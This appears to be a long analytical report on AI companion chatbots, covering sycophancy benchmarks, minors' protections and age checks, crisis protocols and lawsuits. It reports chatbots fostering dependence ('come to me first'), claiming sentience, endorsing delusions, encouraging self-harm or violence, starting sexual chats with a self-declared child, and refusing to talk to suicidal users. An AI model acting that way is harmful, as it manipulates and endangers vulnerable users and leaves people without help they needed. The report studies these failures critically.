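Six of the eight models scored significantly higher under all three pressures at once than in the control condition, while the two Claude models did not. By the twelfth turn, Gemini 3.0 Flash and the Grok models scored above 1.5 overall, and both Claude models scored below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

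Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that the behaviour depends more on training choices than on scale, and that developers can change it.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users and comes from the company whose models scored best. With GPT-5.2 as a second judge, the ranking was almost the same, but the ratio between the highest and lowest scores fell from 7.1 to 2.4, and only four models showed a significant rise under combined pressure. Singh and colleagues say that the benchmark still needs to be checked against human raters.

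The benchmark also leaves out minors, and it tests how a model responds to a user's advances, not whether the model makes its own. A developer would have to test goodbyes and notifications separately. A low score also doesn't show that the chatbot helped the widower, since it could get one by rebuffing him. The developer needs to know both whether the chatbot avoided becoming his whole social life and whether it helped him.

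### Whether simulated care deceives, and whether reminders help

Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, argues that human-like chatbots misuse people's expectation that a speaker means what they say and wants mutual understanding. A chatbot can imitate such a speaker without any inner life, often for a company that wants to prolong the conversation for its own purposes, and Heesen compares these systems to a wolf in sheep's clothing.

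The natural reply is that people who know they are talking to a machine are not deceived. A recorded apology for a late train deceives no one, and a chatbot's "I'm sorry you had such a bad day" seems equally harmless, at least for an adult who takes it as a polite phrase.

But people can know that something is a machine and still have false beliefs about it. A user who doesn't know how the software works may take "I was lonely while you were away" to mean that something was running all day. "I'll never leave you" is a promise about what the developer will do, and she can't assess it just by knowing that Sam is an AI. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that many teenagers can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" at the same time. Claims like these can therefore deceive people who know they are talking to an AI, although expressions of care are not deceptive in themselves.

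Heesen's point about the company's purposes holds even when users have no false beliefs about the chatbot. Participants in the farewell experiment had been told that they were talking to an AI companion, and many still felt they had to be polite to it. A company manipulates users when it exploits that habit to keep them in the conversation.

Heesen recommends labelling AI, which prevents people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. Labels seem to do much less against flattery. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 adults replies to an imagined conflict and told them that the replies came either from a person or from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the label made no significant difference to how far sycophantic replies swayed them. Warnings about flattery may not be enough either. Singh and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which even an ideally rational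 user who has been warned about sycophancy can spiral into delusion.

Cheng and colleagues tested a single label on a single reply, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of repeated reminders on someone who has been attached to a companion for months. A sensible policy is for the chatbot to answer truthfully whenever a user asks what it is, and to correct specific misunderstandings as they arise. If the woman with the interview apologises for leaving Sam alone, the reply "Nothing was running while you were away" is more informative than a banner saying "This is an AI", though neither would make it acceptable for the chatbot to beg her to stay.

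### The case for warmth

A cold chatbot would also fail people. In the fifteen-minute experiments, a caring companion relieved loneliness more than a formal assistant did. Singh and colleagues cite research by Maples and colleagues in which some Replika users said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts, though other researchers have since added important caveats. For a teenager who is afraid to tell anyone about a problem, a kind reply may make it easier to approach an adult.

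But warmth led to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which is a reason for restraint. The best default for a general chatbot is probably a kind manner with honest content, without the eagerness for a relationship that the warmest versions in the trial showed.

Adults may reasonably want more than the default. Knox and colleagues distinguish what people want now from what they want to want, as when a smoker who hopes to quit asks for a cigarette. A woman may enjoy a romance with a jealous character tonight and still want to keep her friends. A developer that refused her the character would be paternalistic, but one that considered only tonight's choice would ignore her wish to keep her friends.

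A developer could let a user who wants a jealous companion choose that character and decide beforehand how to step out of the story, perhaps with a button that ends the role-play at once. Jealousy within the story is then fiction she has asked for. If the character still pleads with her to stay after she has pressed the button, the developer can't defend the pleading as her choice.

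## Deciding what minors may use and checking who is a minor

If a 14-year-old asks for a jealous companion character, the developer can't justify providing it as respect for her considered choice, as it might with an adult. The developer has to decide what she may use instead. It also has to find out that she is 14, preferably without requiring every adult to show identification.

### Why developers may owe adolescents more

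Neugnot-Cerioli argues that developers have particular duties to users aged 13 to 18. The argument rests mostly on general developmental science, and studies of chatbots support only parts of it.

The brain systems that respond to rewards mature earlier than those that restrain impulses and plan ahead. Teenagers also turn from their parents towards their peers and give great weight to signs of acceptance or rejection. A chatbot that always sounds pleased to hear from them offers plenty of acceptance. The evidence on chatbots here comes from the experiment on young adolescents' preference for a friend-like style, which didn't test the effects of using such a chatbot.

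Adolescents' judgement is also still developing. They can reason well when calm but seem more likely to take risks when faced with strong feelings, social feedback or immediate rewards. A 16-year-old might therefore be able to explain why a chatbot isn't a friend, yet still rely on it as one after a quarrel. This example is an extrapolation from research on risk-taking in general.

The argument about friction is the most interesting and the least tested. An unexpected reaction prompts a teenager to revise her beliefs and try something else. Suppose the girl who missed the concert expects her friends to apologize, and they instead tell her that she had ignored them for weeks. That is unpleasant, but she learns from it. A chatbot that agrees with her gives her no reason to revise her beliefs. Cheng and colleagues found that one flattering conversation made adults less willing to make amends,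 but nobody has shown that months of flattery slow a teenager's social learning.

The closest causal evidence from teenagers comes from a field experiment in mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which Neugnot-Cerioli describes. High-school students with a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice. Those who used a version resembling ordinary ChatGPT did worse once they lost access, while a version that gave hints largely avoided this problem. A chatbot that always offers a comforting interpretation of a quarrel might similarly replace practice at handling one, though results from mathematics may not apply to friendship.

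The more a rule would take away from minors, the stronger the evidence for it should be. An inference from developmental science is enough to justify barring a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it was once 15 too, because the teenager loses nothing of value. A rule that stops the teenager from using the chatbot at all needs stronger evidence.

### What children's rights require of a product

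The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) provides a basis for duties that doesn't require proof of harm. It binds governments, not companies, and the United States has never ratified it, so for many developers it is a moral standard unless national law adds legal duties. Neugnot-Cerioli translates its rights into demands on chatbots, and the table adds an example of how a developer could fail to meet each one.

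| Right | What it requires of the product | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Defaults that serve the child, even if others would increase use | Choosing a reply style because teenagers stay longer |
| Privacy | Collect and keep little, avoid sensitive inferences, offer controls a teenager can understand | Building a profile of her moods from her late-night chats |
| Freedom from exploitation | No income that depends on dependence | Selling her a gift for the character after an emotional conversation |
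| Freedom of thought | Encourage reflection and admit uncertainty | Agreeing every night that her friends are false |
| Evolving capacities | Protections that loosen as she matures | The same rules at 13 and at 17 |
| Participation | A real say for young people in the design | One survey after the launch |

Neugnot-Cerioli adds a right to remedy, which means a teenager must be able to report a harm and get a response without a lawyer.

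Few companion apps seem to have met even the procedural part of this standard. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), a UNICEF interview, discusses Firmino's research on more than 100 AI companions, 11 of them in depth. None of the apps reviewed disclosed an assessment of its effects on children's rights or on data protection. When Firmino told the chatbots she tested that she was a child, some immediately began explicit sexual conversations. Only one responded with strong protections, asking her age and adjusting its replies. A better age check would not have protected a child using the others, because Firmino had already told them she was a child.

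Participation is the right that developers can most easily honor in name only. *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice* (Weinberger, 2025) proposes standing councils of young and neurodivergent users. Companies would pay the members, brief them before major launches and let them test long conversations as well as single prompts. Companies would also publish what they changed in response to public comments. A developer could meet these conditions and still ignore its council, but outsiders would be able to see that it had done so.

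### Exclusion, restriction, common protection and parental control

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main feature, by 25 November. Until then they would have a daily limit of two hours, which would shrink over time (Fortune, 2025). According to Internet Matters, a British organisation for children's online safety, teenagers can still register by entering an age between 13 and 17, which nobody checks, and can watch videos and scenes. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that it left other features, such as Stories, open to minors.

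Character.AI's exclusion of minors may outlast the company, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said that the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer was found. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by the end of November it had an opening bid of $10 million for a package that included the app. Any buyer that continues to run the app will have to decide whether to keep the exclusion. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, so its failure doesn't show that a companion business can't survive without minors.

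A general chatbot can exclude minors too. In *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, Koh (2026) calls Anthropic the strictest of the large developers because it requires an account, looks for signs that the user is under 18 and disables accounts it judges to belong to minors. Koh warns, however, that excluded teenagers may move to whichever chatbot has the fewest restrictions.

OpenAI instead offers minors a restricted version of ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes a service for ages 13 to 17 that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The service also reminds users to take breaks and identifies itself as AI. These rules are close to the defaults that the evidence on attachment supports for general chatbots. Google also forbids Gemini from claiming human emotions to registered users under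 18. But teenagers can avoid these restrictions by using ChatGPT or Gemini without signing in.

Written rules also don't guarantee that a chatbot's replies will follow them. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, put 30 hard questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to each of four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Brinsa reports that the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, and that the total reached 98 after they pressed further on the remaining questions. OpenAI objected that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. The test shows how well the safeguards withstand hard, persistent questioning. It didn't measure how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers, and it didn't examine attachment. To study attachment, researchers would have to run a benchmark such as CoMPASS with simulated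 teenagers.

The think-tank analyst Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification and blanket bans, which she regards as failed ideas borrowed from social media policy. She prefers transparency, safeguards against documented harms, and parental controls. OpenAI's controls let parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and manage some settings, but parents can't read the conversations. (A later section covers alerts to parents when a child may be in danger.) Such controls suit families who already talk about chatbot use. They do much less for teenagers whose parents never link the accounts, and those teenagers may be the ones with nobody else to confide in.

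In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that the company agreed to sweeping changes. Meta also runs a chatbot, which 20% of US teenagers said they used in a survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, and safer feeds and messages do not by themselves change what that chatbot says to lonely teenagers.

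Giving all users the same protections avoids the need to check users' ages. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher quoted by Koh, proposes making youth safety filters the default for everyone. This is clearly right for some protections. No adult needs a chatbot that invents a childhood for itself or begs users to stay when they say goodbye, so developers can remove both behaviours for everyone. Romance is different, because adults may reasonably want it and a 13-year-old shouldn't have it.

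The best arrangement therefore probably combines protection from manipulation for everyone, a version for minors without romance or claims that the AI has feelings, and optional parental controls. Excluding minors makes most sense for products that would have little left to offer them without romance or simulated attachment.

### How a service estimates age

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, which costs nothing but doesn't stop children who lie about their age.

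*Behavioural prediction* uses information the developer already holds. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the owner's usual active hours, changes in use over time and the owner's stated age. The system also considers general topics of conversation. A model combines these signals into an estimate, and the company chooses how sure it must be before treating someone as a minor. Questions about school chemistry every weekday afternoon suggest a pupil, but a chemistry teacher might ask them too. When OpenAI isn't confident, it applies the teenage protections.

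*Facial estimation* uses a selfie or a short video. A model trained on faces of known age estimates how old the person looks, without identifying them. Faces don't change abruptly at 18, so the model is most likely to misclassify people aged 16 to 20. A service can reduce the number of minors who pass by accepting only people who look well over 18 and asking the rest for other proof. According to Internet Matters, Character.AI similarly asks for a selfie first, then may ask for an identity document if the selfie is inconclusive.

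*Identity documents* are the most reliable way to check age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes the check run by Persona, the outside company that verifies OpenAI's users. Persona reads the date of birth on a passport or licence and compares the photograph with a live selfie, which makes it harder for a minor to use an older sibling's ID. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the document.

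An *age signal* passes on the result of an age check without the evidence. The messaging platform Discord says that its outside vendors tell it only whether a user is an adult, and that facial estimation runs on the user's device, so the selfie never leaves it. App stores could send chatbots a similar signal. Since April 2026, Singapore has required app stores to keep under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps. A signal limits how many companies see a user's passport, but it is only as accurate as the check that produced it.

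### What the errors mean in practice

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, of which 1,500 belong to minors. Its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the 8,500 adults. The service therefore restricts 1,350 minors and 850 adults, while 150 minors pass as adults. Although the check classifies 90% of users correctly, 39% of the 2,200 restricted users are adults.

The next two rows change one assumption each. In one, the service sets a stricter threshold; in the other, it has fewer minors.

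| Illustrative case | Minors who pass | Adults restricted | Adults among all restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 minors; catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% of adults | 150 | 850 | 39% |
| 1,500 minors; catches 97%, wrongly flags 25% of adults | 45 | 2,125 | 59% |
| 500 minors; catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% of adults | 50 | 950 | 68% |

The stricter threshold stops another 105 minors from passing but also restricts another 1,275 adults. Whether that is justified depends on how severe the restriction is. If an adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses only romantic role-play until she verifies her age, a developer can reasonably be strict. If the developer disables her account, as under a policy of exclusion, she loses the whole service and everything she had stored there, and an imprecise check is harder to justify.

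Appeals correct many of the errors, but adults whom the model wrongly classified as minors have to show their face or identity documents. If 680 of the 850 adults in the first row prove their age this way, 170 remain restricted.

Few real error rates are available. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million minors. The report doesn't give the rate at which adults were misclassified as minors, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold was too lenient or the model was poor. Such errors would matter more if OpenAI launched the erotic mode for adults that it postponed indefinitely in March 2026. A developer that claims its checks work should publish both rates, preferably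 with separate figures for 16- to 20-year-olds.

### Privacy, free expression and teenagers with nobody else

Every method of checking age raises privacy concerns. Documents and selfies can leak, and behavioural prediction requires a company to study people's habits and conversation topics to guess their age, which they may not have wanted to share. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and resented having to give up privacy to get out. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticises OpenAI for presenting Persona's check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometric.

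Checking age on the user's device, deleting the data quickly and sharing only the fact that the user is an adult all reduce the privacy risk. A service can also let people who decline to verify their age keep using the restricted version, as OpenAI generally does. But users still have to trust the company's account of what it deletes, and predicting age from behaviour requires personal data. It seems fair to require that developers never use an age estimate, or the clues behind it, for advertising or to make the product harder to leave.

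The free-expression objection applies to both adults and minors. An adult who wants to discuss an affair or an illegal drug may stay silent if she must first identify herself. Teenagers also have a right to seek information, including about sex and their own identity, and a filter that treats every such question as dangerous would interfere with that right. The best reply is to restrict how a chatbot behaves more than which subjects it discusses. It can explain contraception to a 15-year-old while refusing to flirt with her, and an adult who won't identify herself can still ask it anything a teenager may.

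The strongest case against excluding minors concerns isolated teenagers. Gill, in *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, points out that a ban can deprive a vulnerable teenager of the only listener they regularly turn to. He cites a British survey in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. American schools average 376 students per counsellor, against a recommended 250. Gill also calls age a crude proxy for risk, since a 17-year-old with good friends may be safer than a 19-year-old who has just left home. Weinberger, who is autistic, describes neurodivergent teenagers using a chatbot, which doesn't lose patience, to rehearse difficult conversations.

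However, a young person's need for a companion doesn't prove that using one helps. Gill himself says that isolated and distressed young users may gain most from being heard but are also more likely to become dependent. No trial has yet shown which effect is larger over months. That uncertainty counts against a companion designed to deepen attachment, but it is a poor reason to cut off a teenager who already relies on a chatbot. If the developer had excluded the girl on the thirtieth night, she would have lost her confidant without getting her friends back. A restricted version could still let her confide in it and help her write to her friends.

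Gill would base protection on risk as well as age, intervening more as a user shows signs of dependence or withdrawal. This would spare a 17-year-old with good friends from rules she doesn't need, and it could help a lonely 19-year-old whom an age limit doesn't cover. It would also require the developer to watch both of them more closely. Weinberger warns that an alert to parents about a worrying thought might also reveal a teenager's sexuality or gender identity to a family in which that isn't safe. If the system detects that a teenager is withdrawing, it should normally raise this with her first.

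## Responding when a user is in danger, and answering for failures

If a teenager may be about to hurt herself, it may not be enough for the chatbot to raise the concern with her. Suppose the girl who missed the concert is still confiding in the chatbot five months later, and one night she writes, "I won't be anyone's problem much longer." She may be changing schools, or she may be thinking of suicide. No one at the company is reading the conversation, so the developer needs a crisis protocol, a set procedure for conversations that suggest suicide, self-harm or other serious danger. Each step of the protocol can do too little or too much.

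| Step | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | Look only for words such as "suicide" | Treat a song lyric as a threat |
| Reply | Agree that things are hopeless | Refuse to discuss it and end the chat |
| Offer a helpline | Give no number, or one for another country | Repeat the number after every sad remark |
| Involve a person | Leave a user who has a plan alone with the software | Tell parents whenever their child is unhappy |
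| Record what happened | Keep nothing that an outsider could check | Keep every confession indefinitely |

### Detecting danger in one message and over months

A separate program, often a second language model, can score each message for signs of danger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used one to search 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, not companion apps, but all 19 users had expressed friendship or love for the chatbot.

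The program flagged 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as violent. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent, so 15% of the suicide alerts and 38% of the violence alerts were false. The researchers had chosen a strict setting to limit false alarms, which also makes a program miss more real cases. They found it hard to make the program distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and they warn that people use many euphemisms for suicide.

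False alarms become a bigger problem when a developer checks everyone. Suppose one message in 3,000 is suicidal, roughly the rate among these users' own messages, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 300,000 messages, it flags 95 of the 100 suicidal ones and about 3,000 others, so only 3% of its alerts are real. That is accurate enough to justify the chatbot asking the girl what she meant, which does little harm if she is only changing schools, but not to justify the company ringing her parents.

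Her sentence means more if it follows months of similar remarks. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk after a single mention of self-harm, while the experts looked at whether such remarks recurred or intensified.

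Yu and colleagues suggest that systems look for both single events and patterns. An explicit plan warrants action the first time it appears, but weaker signs can matter more in combination. Suppose one teenage user in 1,000 is in danger, and each of four signs, such as calling herself a burden, is three times as common among those in danger as among other users. One sign raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 0.3%. All four together raise it to about 7.5% if they are independent, and to less if they tend to occur together, as they probably do. A detector that starts afresh with every conversation can't combine signs from different conversations, so it misses this kind of drift.

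### What chatbots say to suicidal and delusional users

In the chats that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain after 66.2% of suicidal messages. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Its replies to violent thoughts were worse. It discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, and the paper gives two different figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. One man wanted to kill staff at an AI company he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him.

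These people came forward because they felt harmed, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The logs show how attachment and delusion can grow together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was more likely to imply that it was sentient, and conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have sent more romantic messages.

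In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models do better. They gave each model 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions, each ending with a user's message, and had another model judge the replies. Behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies tested for it and in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Part of this apparent improvement comes from the researchers' deliberate selection of harmful conversations. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, answered again, its rate was only 50.3%.

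Performance on delusions also says little about performance in a crisis. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% of the originals. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, was about as good as GPT-5.4 at avoiding delusional content but discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time. (Some replies that didn't discourage harm may still have been reasonable, for example if they asked what the user meant.)

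When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A developer that tests its protocol only on short chats will overestimate how well it protects someone like the girl, who has been talking to the chatbot for five months.

The test has limits. The judging method agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, and developers have since replaced the newest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models also had to continue conversations that another chatbot had already led astray, so the test didn't measure whether they might have prevented the crisis earlier. But it also left out stored memories, which might make a real product behave worse.

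A chatbot can also fail by refusing to talk. In *DelusionEval*, refusals made up 5.4% of all replies, but 13.6% of those in conversations chosen because the original chatbot had validated the feelings behind thoughts of self-harm. A user who is told "I can't discuss this" when they first admit to such thoughts may not admit to them again. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed preferred "soft stops". One suggested that a character in a sexual scene could remember his honour and leave the bedroom. That works in a sexual scene, but if the user may be suicidal, the chatbot should drop the story altogether so that they don't mistake its concern for part of the plot.

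The chatbot can withhold information about suicide methods and keep talking. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, but indulging fantasies about suicide may make things worse. A good reply to the girl would acknowledge that she sounds unhappy, ask plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself and whether she is safe tonight, and encourage her to tell someone who can be with her.

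### Bringing in a helpline, a reviewer or a parent

A chatbot has to give a helpline that works where the user is. In the United States people can call or text 988, and in Britain they can ring Samaritans on 116 123. Because some teenagers won't phone a stranger, one of the experts in Yu and colleagues' study suggested offering a direct chat with a human professional. The chatbot should also stay in the conversation after giving the number and ask whether the user has been able to reach anyone, because changing the subject at that point amounts to refusing to help.

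The next step is for a person to review the conversation. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI described changes in August 2025 that would direct ChatGPT users to crisis hotlines and send conversations for human review when someone indicated a risk of physical harm. A reviewer can tell a song lyric from a plan to cause harm. But with the detector in the example above, reviewers would read more than 30 false alarms for every real emergency, and each would expose a private conversation to a stranger. It therefore makes sense for the chatbot to ask a clarifying question first, unless the danger is already clear.

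Parents and experts disagreed about when to alert parents. Many of the parents Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as suicide, and one wanted to know "even if it's the most minor conversation". The experts generally wanted alerts only for crises such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. They feared that teenagers who felt watched would stop confiding, and that some parents would overreact. One expert would have reported any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would, while another would have responded to a passing remark by suggesting a hotline and told the parents if it became a pattern.

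Both groups wanted an alert to explain the concern and suggest how to talk about it, rather than include a raw transcript. The main interviews included only eight parents and 13 experts, so they show the reasons for each view but not how common it is. They also left out the teenagers whose privacy was at stake.

Young people in the Netherlands wanted a gentler step before referral to professional help, in which the chatbot would find true stories by others who had faced a similar problem, such as someone with few friends who had learned to make them. *Operationalizing Governance for Youth-Facing LLM Well-being Support* (Guan, Goeschl and colleagues, 2026) drew on workshops and interviews with 38 young people, parents and youth care workers. The parents and care workers put more weight on limits to what the chatbot may discuss and on referral to human help.

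Guan and colleagues studied support for people who are not yet ill, and they don't specify when a referral should replace a story. A peer's story about patching up a quarrel might have helped the girl in the first month, but it would not be enough after she has written that she won't be anyone's problem much longer.

The experts seem right about ordinary sadness, because if alerts make the girl stop confiding, the developer loses its chance to notice something worse. The parents' case becomes much stronger once she describes a plan, because a parent, unlike a company, can sit with her. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, are closer to the experts' view. Trained staff review possible emergencies and, if they see signs of acute distress, alert parents who have linked their accounts. Where possible, the chatbot should tell the teenager beforehand that an alert is going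 out and what it will say. If she is afraid of her parents, the developer needs another way to get her help, such as a crisis service.

### Keeping a record that others can check

Afterwards, an outside reviewer should be able to see what the detector flagged, which version of the model replied, whether a person looked at the case, how long that took, and why they did or didn't act. Repeated alerts with no recorded decision are a clear sign that the developer has neglected its duty.

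These records also matter to people other than the user. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court for protection from a former boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation.

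Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These cases may reveal early warning signs. A developer should also publish estimates of how many real dangers its detector misses and how many of its alerts are false. It can estimate the misses by having clinicians read a sample of unflagged conversations.

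### Whether a company is responsible for what its character says

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides reportedly rose among young men, apparently because they identified with its hero. Few people would hold Goethe responsible for those deaths. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues ask why a company should be more responsible for its chatbot than Goethe was for his novel. They accept that a chatbot is a fictional character in a game of make-believe, and that a character can deeply move people who know it isn't real.

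Their argument rests on an ordinary duty of care. A maker is morally responsible for harm their creation contributes to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. Goethe had little ability to do either, since he couldn't watch his readers or rewrite the copies they had bought. The developer of an online game can spot harmful patterns among players and change the rules. An AI company has even more power because it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and alter the character at any time. It can foresee that some users will mention suicide and that some replies will make things worse, even though it can't predict each sentence.

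Voinea and colleagues add that companies create "leaky" fiction, which blurs the line between fiction and reality. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an end, a chatbot is always available, remembers the user's life and appears in the kind of window she uses to text her friends. Voinea and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that users write half of the story themselves. Their answer is more convincing for the girl than for an adult who has deliberately set up a dark role-play and knows how to leave it.

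Although their argument relies heavily on monitoring, Voinea and colleagues don't reward companies for choosing not to monitor, because they also hold companies responsible for risks that could have been anticipated without monitoring. A fiduciary duty to investigate would have the same effect. Their argument has less force when people run a model at home, as does Lange's argument about the power to rewrite a companion.

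A company can also breach its duty without having caused a particular death, because the person might have died anyway. Voinea and colleagues ask companies to take reasonable precautions, not to prevent every harm. But if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts, the company may have to restrict or withdraw the chatbot.

### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

Courts have so far established very little about whether chatbots contributed to users' deaths. A judge who refuses to dismiss a complaint has generally assumed that its allegations are true in order to decide whether the law would offer a remedy, and a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided.

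Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The two sides had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle with other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

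In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that he had been at risk long before and had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The allegation about the flags and OpenAI's statement about seeking help could both be true, in which case the protocol would have detected the danger and repeatedly offered help without ever bringing in a person.

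In February 2026 a California judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI because they raise common questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the cases were to be paused until a trial judge was assigned. The order concerns only how the cases are handled and makes no finding against OpenAI. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

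Other cases concern harm to third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that a related pending state-court case was not reason enough to throw out his estate's suit. The ruling was procedural and doesn't show that the allegation is true.

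Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that a harmful product was safe. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

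Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, notes that the eight states rely on consumer protection law. Such claims can generally succeed if a company misled the public, even without proof that its product caused a particular death, so the states may have less to prove about individual users than the families do.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, so receiving an order isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

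### Defects, free speech and causation

Plaintiffs who sue over a defective product needn't prove carelessness, but they must show the defect caused an injury. The plaintiffs in the consolidated California cases argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. They say it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

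Character.AI argued that its chatbot wasn't a product in the legal sense and that the harm came from words. The judge in *Garcia* let claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not if they concerned the ideas expressed in it. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because a design fault such as sycophancy shows up only in what the chatbot says. One possible test is whether the developer could fix the problem without banning a subject or an opinion. By this test, a chatbot has a design fault if its character stays in the story when a user says she wants to die, but not if the character expresses a bleak view of life.

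Character.AI also invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. It argued that users have a right to receive what its characters say, much as they have a right to read novels. US courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed songs and games for suicides. At that stage, the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on the question.

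Voinea and colleagues' argument that a chatbot is a fictional character seems to support Character.AI's comparison, but it also shows where the comparison fails. A novelist cannot see that a reader has just said she is in danger, or change the next page in response. The free-speech defence is therefore stronger against a suit over a character's opinions than against one over a company's failure to act on a warning.

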